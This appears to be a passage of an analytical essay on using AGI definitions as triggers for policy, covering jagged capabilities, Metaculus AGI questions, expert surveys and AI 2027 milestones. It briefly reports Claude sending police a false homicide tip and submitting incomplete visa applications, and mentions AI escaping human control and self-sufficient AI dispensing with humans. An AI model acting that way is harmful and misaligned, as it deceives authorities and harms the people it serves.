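The last term is the date when AI meets the definition, so the harm becomes possible on or before that date. The proof does not depend on a normal distribution or any assumption about correlation.

If a harm needs the binding task, it can become possible on the same date that AI meets the definition. Otherwise it normally becomes possible earlier. In the example with independent tasks, a harm that needs 4 of 100 tasks becomes possible around 2031.1, more than four years before AI meets the definition. The gap would be longer for a cyberattack, which needs programming, a skill labs train very hard, and doesn't need tasks like folding laundry. A harm that is possible isn't necessarily likely, since somebody still has to attempt it or an AI system has to go wrong.

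The Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons not to make the subset too small. Morris and colleagues point out that planning a biological attack or carrying out a complex cyberattack takes reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together. They also expect a system that is very weak in some ability, such as memory or planning, to have little effect on society even if it is excellent at mathematics. They suggest that a very uneven AI might pose less risk of escaping human control, because it would depend on people to fill its gaps.

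Because of all this, a harm can arrive later than the most impressive ability it requires. But it can still arrive before AI can do everything on the list, because the levels Hᵢ can be modest for memory and high for coding. A person can also supply the missing abilities, as in Karnofsky's example of a weapons coach, where the AI never has to handle a test tube. Morris and colleagues themselves think that highly uneven systems could transform society long before AI reaches a minimum level across all skills.

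The subset result has two exceptions. The first is a harm that needs an ability well above the definition's bar. This matters most for definitions with a low bar. The median adult can't write code or culture a virus, so AI could match the median adult at everything and still be far from helping with a serious attack. The exception matters much less if the definition requires AI to match the best professionals, although some harms might need even more ability than that.

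The other exception is a harm that requires an ability missing from the list. A definition limited to cognitive tasks doesn't cover a harm that requires capable robots. The gap is less obvious in lists drawn from human psychology, which Morris and colleagues warn can make people overlook important skills that models have and humans don't. For example, a list of things individual people do might leave out coordinating thousands of copies of oneself.

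Some harms come from a strength combined with a weakness. Coey gives the example of an AI that is good at explaining bioweapons but bad at judging moral intent. If the AGI definition includes judging intent, an AI that meets it no longer has that weakness, so the danger can only arise before the definition is met. A trigger that requires every task is always too late for harms of this kind.

### One system or several

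So far Tᵢ has meant the date on which some AI system first manages task i, whichever system that is. Definitions that require a single system, as the forecasting site Metaculus does in its AGI questions, can add a further wait. Let Tᵢₛ be the date on which system s manages task i. If several systems can share the work, the date is the largest over tasks of the smallest over systems. If one system has to do everything, the order is reversed:

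maxᵢ minₛ Tᵢₛ ≤ minₛ maxᵢ Tᵢₛ.

The inequality holds because no system can do a task earlier than the first system that can do it. Suppose system A can prove theorems from 2026 and repair a sink from 2031, while system B can repair a sink from 2028 and prove theorems from 2033. Together they can do both tasks in 2028, but neither can do both alone until A can in 2031.

The two dates would be the same if one system led on every task. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that no single model leads on all benchmarks, and they argue for systems that split a problem up and send the parts to different agents. Eric Drexler had already described AI automating human tasks piecemeal, as a growing collection of services, in his 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*. According to a 2019 response on the blog Thinking Complete, such services would plausibly replace people at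 most cognitively difficult jobs significantly before any one system could do nearly all cognitive tasks.

Single models have since become more general than this picture suggests. The same model now proves theorems and writes software, so the extra wait may be short for cognitive tasks. It is probably longer for task lists that include physical work, since developers may keep building language models and robot controllers separately.

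There may also be little reason to build the unified system. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that a top model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will keep using cheaper specialists and ways of passing work between them. One agent could find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyze the trend, together producing a financial report that none could produce alone. Tomašev and colleagues call a group that reaches general ability in this way "patchwork AGI". They warn that it may have no clear moment of arrival and that people may not recognize it immediately. They say it could also arrive suddenly, if somebody introduces a better way of distributing work among existing agents.

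Requiring a single system to do every task delays the trigger but not the harm, because attackers can use one model to find a software flaw and another to write the phishing email.

### Tasks added later

Adding a task to the list can't bring forward the date when AI meets the definition, and it may delay it. In the example, an eleventh independent task with the same distribution as the others would add only about seven weeks. But people tend to add tasks that AI still fails rather than choose them at random. If somebody adds one whenever AI is about to finish the list, AI never meets the definition.

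ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, uses something close to an open-ended list. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and builds tests to find what AI still lacks. "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI," the project team wrote when it previewed the games, according to The Decoder. GPT-6 Astra later came close to a perfect score and used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls this a major milestone but not AGI, and mentions open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself as possible subjects for the next tests.

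ARC Prize had stated at the launch that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it wasn't moving the goalposts in bad faith. Adding tests is sensible in a research program, but it would work poorly in a contract because one side could keep adding them.

### When a bottleneck breaks

Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers who coined "jagged frontier", explains why solving one task can affect far more than that task. In *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, he writes, "A system is only as functional as its worst components," and calls those components bottlenecks. In one study, GPT-4.1 took two days to redo 12 Cochrane reviews, which are careful summaries of medical research, while people would have needed about 12 work-years. The model was more accurate than the human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for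 unpublished data. These limitations accounted for less than 1% of the errors, but somebody still had to handle those cases.

Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems, to describe a single technical or social problem that holds back a whole system. AI labs work hardest on such problems once they become obvious, and when they solve one, the rest of the system can advance at once. Mollick's example is slide presentations. Models had been able to summarize a book well for more than a year, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Then Google's image generator became good enough to draw each slide as a picture, including the words, which made the ability to summarize much more useful.

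Coey's simple model shows how large such a jump can be. A job consists of steps that must all succeed, so the chance of completing it is the product of the chances for each step. If an AI has a 99% chance of success on each of nine steps and a 5% chance on the tenth, it completes the job about 4.6% of the time. Raising the weak step to 99% raises this to about 90%, a twentyfold increase. The jump is much smaller if a person can cheaply take over the weak step, because most of the benefit is then already available, as it was with the Cochrane reviews. Better AI also doesn't remove every bottleneck. Clinical trials still need time to recruit and monitor patients, however quickly AI finds candidate drugs.

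ARC-AGI-3 shows how fast a weak score can rise. Every leading system scored below 1% when the benchmark launched, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol later set a record of 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports. Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 29, 2026) attributes part of the low score to the official test setup, which didn't let the model keep its earlier reasoning. The score tripled when OpenAI allowed this and compressed long histories.

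Five weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's own way of preserving the model's reasoning. The choice of setup would have decided whether the model met a trigger with a pass mark of 90% that day. By November 17, GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

Puzzle games are easier to improve at than nursing or construction, so this doesn't show that AI will master every binding task so quickly. But a trigger that depends on one weakness can seem remote and then be met within a few months, and Mollick expects little warning when a lab breaks through. Hiring security staff or finding a safer way to store a model's weights can easily take longer than that.

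## Metaculus: two AGI questions held open by a video game and a model car

The forecasting site Metaculus combines predictions from the public into a community forecast. It has two questions about when AGI will arrive, and each defines AGI by four tests that a single system must pass. The last test to be passed therefore determines the date, as it would with a longer list.

### Four tests for "weakly general" AI

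On January 18, 2020, a Metaculus user listed as Anthony opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The original text, reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), begins with how much experts disagreed. In one survey, half of AI researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, while a fifth didn't expect the chance to reach 50% until 2100 or later. Anthony hoped Metaculus forecasters could narrow the range, and set four tests.

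| Test | Result required | Fine print |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | pass reliably | of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize |
| Winograd schemas | 90% or more | a "robust" version, such as Winogrande, on which people also score at least 90% |
| SAT mathematics | 75th percentile of that year's students (a score of 600 in 2016) | from images of the exam pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data |
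| Montezuma's Revenge | explore all 24 rooms | from the screen and standard controls, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play |

The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest whose silver award was for a program that judges couldn't tell from a person in typed conversation. Winograd schemas test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small", "it" means the suitcase. Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 video game about exploring an underground maze full of traps. AI researchers have long used it as a hard test because a program that learns by trial and error scores almost nothing until it has made a long series of correct moves.

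Anthony says a typical college-educated person could easily do all of this. That is doubtful for the SAT, since about three quarters of test takers score below the 75th percentile.

The system must also be "unified", which means it should be able to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or identify objects while it plays the game. Anthony added this requirement to rule out four specialized programs wired together. In 2020 Google DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 Atari games in the usual benchmark, as the blog post *Atari early* discusses. But Agent57 only played Atari games, so it could not have resolved the question.

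A direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers is enough to resolve the question. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. Metaculus also has a resolution council for disputed questions, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki.

### Three tests passed and one left

In mid-February 2026 Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests as passed, according to Blockchain News: a Turing-type test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd test by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4. That left only the Atari game. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a 2025 blog post about an OpenAI agent that operates a computer, had already described the question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020, and says the game and the one-system rule have kept it open.

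Mollick's count is a reasonable summary of what AI can do, but it wouldn't resolve the question, which requires one model to pass every test. The three passes he counts came from three different models. Newer models can very probably do whatever GPT-3 and GPT-4 could, so running the tests again would mostly close this gap.

The limit on how many SAT exams can be in the training data is a bigger obstacle. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text from the web, where practice exams are common, and developers rarely publish a full list of what they used. A model could get every SAT problem right and still fail this test because its training data included a tenth exam. Few developers would filter their training data just to satisfy a forecasting question.

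GPT-6 Astra then made progress on the remaining test. In September 2026 the investor Joey Krug published a video of the model playing Montezuma's Revenge. Krug wasn't sure that this met the detailed criteria, because the model paused to think.

Whether the pauses matter depends on the purpose of the 100-hour limit. Anthony may have wanted to limit practice, so that a program couldn't succeed by playing for centuries of game time. If so, only time inside the game counts, and the program can think between moves. The phrase "the equivalent of" supports this reading, since researchers often train programs on simulated games that run much faster than the original. But "real-time play" could also mean that the system has to react at the game's own speed, as a person does. The first reading fits the wording better, though a committee could reasonably choose the second.

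The test also requires the system to learn the game. Guides to Montezuma's Revenge have been online for decades, and a language model's training data probably includes some of them. Anthony limited the number of SAT exams in the training data but set no explicit limit on game guides, although the words "just visual inputs" might exclude them.

GPT-6 Astra's results on other games suggest that learning isn't the main difficulty. When ARC Prize tested it on unfamiliar puzzle games, it built a compact model of each game from what it saw and wrote the mechanics as logical rules. But those games wait for the player to move, so the results aren't evidence of how well it plays at speed.

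The question doesn't seem to have resolved since Krug's video. Metaculus still listed it as open in late October 2026, with a median forecast of September 3, 2027. But its figures were identical in late July, so the October listing may have been out of date. Nobody appears to have reported a resolution by early December.

### The stricter question and its model car

Metaculus has a second question whose title differs only in asking about the first "general AI system". *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on the prediction market Manifold, copies its criteria so that people can bet on it. The second question uses a different human baseline from the first, requiring only that the tests be possible for "at least some humans".

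The Turing test lasts two hours and is adversarial, meaning the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine. They can send pictures and audio as well as text. GPT-4.5's success in a Turing-type test doesn't show that it would pass this one.

The second test requires a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent. The AI can use any suitable robotic hardware, but it must work autonomously from instructions written for people.

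The coding test uses APPS, a collection of programming problems. The system must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems with the first program it submits for each. This would be much easier if the system could submit many programs and keep the best.

The remaining test uses a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, usually called MMLU. In the wording that Manifold copied, a system must average 90% across the subjects and score at least 75% in every one, so one of the four conditions contains a weakest-link criterion. Suppose a system scores 95% in 56 subjects and 60% in the last. Its average is about 94.4%, but it fails the MMLU test, and therefore the whole question, because of one subject. If enough of the official answers in that subject were wrong, even a model that knew the right answers would fail.

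By March 2026, when Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* saved the Metaculus page, the rule for individual subjects was gone and the MMLU test required only a 90% average. A system could then get every question in one subject wrong and still pass if it averaged about 91.6% in the other 56. The change allows more uneven ability on this test, but a system still has to pass all four tests.

AI has probably passed the two written tests, or could if somebody ran them carefully. By 2025, leading language models averaged more than 90% on MMLU. Systems that now write most of the code at leading labs can probably solve interview-level programming problems. The two-hour Turing test is harder to judge, partly because few people have a reason to organize one, and companies that sell AI assistants gain little by training them to pass as human under hostile questioning.

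The model car is the task most likely to delay resolution. OpenAI's launch results for GPT-6 Astra included no physical work, so they don't show how close the company is to completing it. Under the criteria, one satisfactory demonstration would be enough, even after many failed attempts, and a robot that assembled another complicated kit might also count as "sufficiently similar". But someone still has to build the robot and choose to demonstrate it doing this kind of work.

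### How the forecasts moved

Forecasts for weakly general AI first moved much earlier and then drifted later. The Decoder reported in 2023 that the median had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. When Manifold users opened a market called *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median was October 18, 2025, and the Metaculus question was still open when that date passed.

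Blockchain News also reported Mollick's observation that forecasters in early 2026 expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. This fits The Decoder's figures only if most of the forecast's fall from 2042 happened before ChatGPT.

These are the medians that Metaculus showed at several points over the following year.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
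|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | May 2, 2027 | not available |
| August 2025 | April 19, 2027 | not available |
| Late October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 15, 2026 | not available | September 2032 |
| June 20, 2026 | June 23, 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 26, 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |

In late October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was two years away. Eight months later it was still two years away, although models had improved a great deal. Forecasters were also very unsure. In June 2026 the middle half of the forecast ran from November 2026 to March 2032, a range of more than five years, even though by Mollick's count the only requirement left to meet was one Atari game.

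Both medians then moved earlier within about five weeks, by more than nine months for weakly general AI and more than two years for general AI. An old video game and a robot building a model car have little in common, so news about those particular tests is unlikely to explain both changes. Forecasters were probably reacting to AI progress in general, which is sensible if the dates when AI can do different tasks are correlated.

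### Written criteria or the general idea of AGI?

People who quote these forecasts usually treat them as dates for AGI. Critics have objected for years that the first question covers only its four written tests, not weak AGI. If forecasters follow the wording closely, the median could be late because nobody arranges a demonstration, or early because a system passes the tests without being good at much else. If they answer according to their general idea of AGI, the wording hardly matters, and nobody can tell which idea each forecaster had in mind.

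Some forecasters do read the criteria. One Manifold trader bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified" rule. Andy Matuschak called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" but kept this judgment separate from the Metaculus question, describing its criteria as stronger.

Defenders of the tests reply that four unrelated tasks are much harder when one system has to do them all. A system that can hold a conversation, read an exam page and learn a game from the screen can presumably do many other things. Some forecasters also think the game is essential, because passing only the other tests would fall far short of anything people would call AGI. This defense was stronger in 2020, when few systems did well on such different tasks.

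Another Metaculus question suggests that forecasters don't apply the criteria consistently. It covers the time between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and its median in the 2026 listing was 28.1 months. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for an AI that can build the model car. This seems inconsistent because a superintelligent system should be able to follow the instructions for a model kit. The October 2025 figures imply a wider gap, with superintelligence in mid-2030 and general AI in June 2033.

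A gap of nearly three years is hard to explain if everyone had the written tests in mind, but it doesn't prove a contradiction. Adding two medians doesn't generally give the median of the total, and only about 360 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Some forecasters may also think that a superintelligent AI could lack a suitable robot.

In another Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), forecasters predicted when AI would be able to learn the game in less than 30 minutes. The median in one saved forecast was January 2026, though only 61 people had answered. In the summer of 2025, forecasters on the main question expected weakly general AI more than a year later, even though that question allows 100 hours. A specialized program might satisfy the 30-minute question, so the difference could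 reflect the main question's one-system rule, or an expectation that nobody would test all four tasks properly.

Other people worry that the stricter question is too easy. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76%, though with hardly any traders. Its creator worried that a model unable to develop new abilities for itself could pass every test. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander makes a broader complaint about forecasting sites, joking that they are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria".

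### What would a promise tied to these questions have done?

Neither question came with a commitment to act. But if a government had promised in 2020 to introduce emergency AI controls when the weakly general question resolved, it would apparently still have been waiting in October 2026. By then GPT-6 Astra could turn some recently found software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI had its automated research intern. Anthropic had also disclosed, as AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) noted, that Claude had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications through a State Department website.

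The four tests have little connection to abilities like these, so they could have triggered the controls too early as well as too late. An AI isn't dangerous just because it scores 600 on SAT mathematics and finishes an old video game. If a lab had built a system only to meet this question's criteria, the controls might have started years before there was much harm for them to prevent.

A promise to act after AI passed any three of the four tests would have taken effect sooner. By Mollick's count, AI had passed three by the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, if different models could pass different tests. But someone who read the SAT rule strictly could have disagreed with that count, and the government would have needed its own way to settle the dispute.

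Another problem is that Metaculus dates the resolution to the first day a system and its capabilities became public, even if the judges accept the system later. If a committee decided in 2027 that GPT-6 Astra had qualified at its launch, the official date would be in September 2026. That is right for scoring forecasts, but a government can't go back and start its controls in September. Its deadline would have to run from the committee's decision, so it would lose the months spent on the dispute.

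Developers would also have some control over the trigger. A credible statement from OpenAI that its model meets all four criteria could resolve the question, but OpenAI has no duty to make one. If resolving the question brought new restrictions on OpenAI, the company would have a reason to avoid both the statement and the tests.

The government could have used the forecast instead and promised to start preparing once the median was less than two years away. According to the dates in the table, this condition held in July and August 2025 and, just barely, in late October. It failed by three days on June 20, 2026, and held again by July 26. This rule would have given earlier warning than the resolution, but the government would have had to decide beforehand whether to stop preparing if the median moved back. A rule that kept preparation going once it had started would have worked better here.

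If the July 2026 median is right, a promise to wait for the stricter question to resolve would probably have meant doing nothing until about 2030. An AI doesn't need to be able to assemble a model Ferrari to help an attacker break into a computer network. The two-year version of the promise wouldn't have helped either, because in July 2026 the median was still more than four years away.

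## Expert surveys and scenario forecasts: every task, every job, or the first automated coder

Metaculus forecasters answer questions about a few specific tests, but the best-known surveys of AI researchers have asked about everything people do. Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the largest one in the fall of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports responses from 2,778 people who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals, 15% of those contacted. That response rate is about normal for so large a survey, though Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field.

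Two of the questions were about AI outperforming human workers. One concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other concerned "full automation of labor", which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do each of them better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents were told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to judge what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

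Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance for every task in 2047, but not until 2116 for every occupation.

### Why the two dates are about seventy years apart

In all three surveys in the series, respondents put full automation of labor much later than machines that can do every task. In the first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers put full automation 122 years away. This order is wrong, because jobs include only some of the tasks people do. Machines that can do every task can also do every job, so full automation of labor should come first or at the same time.

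| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may have counted physical work as part of jobs but not of tasks, or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. The question about occupations also came after respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over.

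The effect of those earlier questions seems the most instructive for all-tasks definitions. Somebody who has just thought of a job that will be very hard to automate will probably take "all" more literally than somebody who reads "every task" and pictures tasks in general. Another survey result supports this. Respondents expected AI to need 27 years, until 2050, to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which is three years later than the forecast for AI being able to do every task. A forecast for every task shouldn't be earlier than the forecast for one of them, although the difference is small and different people answered the two questions.

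Even a single definition produced very different dates, depending on how the question was asked. Half the respondents named the year by which the probability would reach a given level, and the other half gave probabilities for given years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34.

A government that used this survey to decide when to have AI controls ready could have picked 2047 or 2116, depending on which question it read. Planning for a 10% chance would have narrowed the gap, since those dates were 2027 and 2037. Neither definition would work well as the trigger for the controls, because both depend on what machines people could build. Nobody can observe that directly, and companies may never build a machine for a task with no market.

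The respondents were also poor at guessing which tasks AI would find hardest. When they named jobs likely to be among the last automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 22. AI is now proving such theorems, while electricians still wire houses. Computer jobs could still be among the last to become fully automatable, since engineers direct the AI that writes their code. But anyone drafting an all-tasks trigger should assume that experts can't tell years in advance which task AI will master last.

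### Newer panels

Other surveys have used definitions that allow some failures. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey whose definition required machines collectively to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of the tasks in O*NET, a US database of occupations. Because the threshold applies to all the tasks together, AI could fail at every task in a small profession and still meet the definition.

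The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives recent results from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people whose forecasts in tournaments have been very accurate). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. An AI that could do 99% of the tasks in every occupation except one, and 85% in that one, would have passed the 2019 survey's 90% rule but would fail this definition.

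The panel answered in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, so that year is not their even-odds date for AGI. The panelists were also predicting one another's opinions, which makes the answers harder to interpret. After criticism, the institute corrected an error involving this kind of question in *Introducing LEAP*, its report on earlier results.

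The same experts expected AI to transform society well before it met the definition of AGI. On average, they gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as electricity did. Their other answers imply about a 20% chance that AGI arrives by 2039.

Some of their forecasts quickly went out of date. They expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be about three and a half hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

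### AI 2027 and its milestones

Some forecasters have replaced the single date for AGI with a sequence of milestones. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, AI takes over coding at a leading company, then AI research, and then becomes superintelligent, all during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

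The first milestone was the "superhuman coder". According to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, a company has one if it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent doing the coding in AI research 30 times as fast. The definition excludes choosing which experiments to run. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replaced this with a simpler milestone, the Automated Coder. Benjamin Todd's early 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?* lists the project's current sequence of milestones.

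| Milestone | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | AI leads the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person leads the median researcher |
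| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | On virtually all cognitive tasks, AI leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional |

Only the last two are all-tasks definitions. The Automated Coder doesn't have to beat engineers at every part of their job, because great speed can make up for some clumsiness. But if the engineers do something indispensable that AI can't, the company would have to keep them. How much a weakness matters therefore depends on how much it would harm the company.

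Coding comes first partly because AI is likely to master it early, for the reasons Toner gives, and partly because it is a large part of AI research. An Automated Coder would let a company run far more experiments. The rest of AI research is mostly what the project calls research taste, or good judgment about what to study and which experiments to try. An AI that also had research taste could do the whole job of an AI researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, explains why this is a separate milestone from an AI that does all white-collar work. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher can use it to build better AI, and so would soon have the broader system too. If this is right, the dates for most cognitive tasks depend on when AI research is automated, so that milestone is a useful warning.

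However, AI's coding ability is also uneven. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check than on METR's tasks. The writer had expected a factor of about four. On typical tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's. A model can therefore rebuild a very large program that has good automatic tests but still be unable to replace the engineers at an AI company.

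### How the forecasters revised their dates

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's previous model had. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was then late 2029, and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. By spring, Kokotajlo's had moved earlier to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

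Part of Kokotajlo's change came from a judgment about how good an Automated Coder would have to be. He lowered the time horizon he thought it would need, at 80% success, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call it a huge weakness of the method that they don't know which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

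In August they therefore added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is u today and U when the Automated Coder arrives, and uplift minus one doubles every d months, the wait in months is

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 at the milestone and a doubling time of 5 months. These estimates put the milestone about 21 months later, in May 2028. Replacing 20 with 32, the full model's figure, adds less than four months, so this method is much less sensitive to where the milestone is set.

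The forecast is very sensitive to the starting uplift. In a survey of Anthropic's employees, the average estimate of their own uplift was 4. With that figure and a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the forecasters derived from Anthropic's surveys, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2027. But a METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who find AI useful were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. With that figure and his doubling time of 5 months, the date moves to spring 2030.

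The project also tried extrapolating from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. The forecasters found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement is only modest evidence, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs for it.

The biggest revision came in November, after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues take the estimate to mean that AI makes progress there about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. He had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. All the forecasters now expect one in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar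 work arrives before 2028. Mowshowitz thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not, and worries that some people are overreacting.

Comparing *AI 2027* with real events has given equally unstable results. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction, and that uplift, the speed-up from AI, was at only 17% of the predicted level. By November, Lifland and colleagues considered uplift to be five months *ahead* of the scenario. Their theory depends on uplift more than on any other quantity, and uplift is one of the hardest to measure.

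This group and the expert panel disagree widely about when AI will outperform excellent professionals at nearly all non-physical work. One puts the date around 2050, while the other gives roughly even odds that it will happen before 2028. Timing explains some of the gap, since the panel answered six months before METR's report. The wording can't explain much of it, because both groups were asked about the same level of ability. They probably disagree mainly about whether automated AI research would quickly produce AI that can do everything else.

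### Scoring each ability at two levels

Ajeya Cotra has a simpler way of recording a partial crossing. In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra set a low bar and a high bar for each of five kinds of task, giving AI about an 80% chance of reaching the low bar by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of reaching the high one. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum) gives the scores as of August 13.

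| Kind of task | Low bar | Status | High bar | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing video games | play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | met | match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | not met |
| Logistics | organize a child's birthday party | unclear | organize a wedding for 100 guests | far from met |
| Video | make a coherent four-minute film | close | make a film of festival quality, over ten minutes long | not met |
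| Game design | make a passable two-hour visual novel | probably met | make an excellent ten-hour text adventure, or an excellent visual novel | not met |
| Mathematics | solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | met | write a paper for a top journal | ambiguous |

This is much more informative about AI in August 2026 than a statement that AGI had or hadn't arrived. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics with computer-checked proofs, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the papers. Cotra had mainly been thinking of the mathematics and considered the prediction "beaten in spirit". A government that had promised to act once AI met the high bar would still have had to decide whether clear writing was part of the test.

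Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than expected in January, but didn't think this should automatically raise the odds of more extreme events. The milestone tasks had to be easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. In January, Cotra had given a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance of AI that beats the top experts in every field.

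This list wouldn't make a good trigger, because an AI that can plan a birthday party doesn't call for emergency powers. The format could work for more dangerous abilities, with some preparation due when an AI passes the low bar and stronger measures when it passes the high one. The bars would have to be far enough apart to leave time between them, and Cotra decided in retrospect that the two for video were too close together.

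### Saying what is expected instead of "AGI"

Toner recommends dropping the term AGI in most cases. Toner thinks people who use it to predict that the world will change fundamentally should name the development that would cause the change and explain why. One of Toner's examples is fully automated AI research, which could cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Another is AI that adapts as well as people do, which could cause massive, permanent job losses. A third is self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need humans for energy or chips and could dispense with them. A fourth is AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it.

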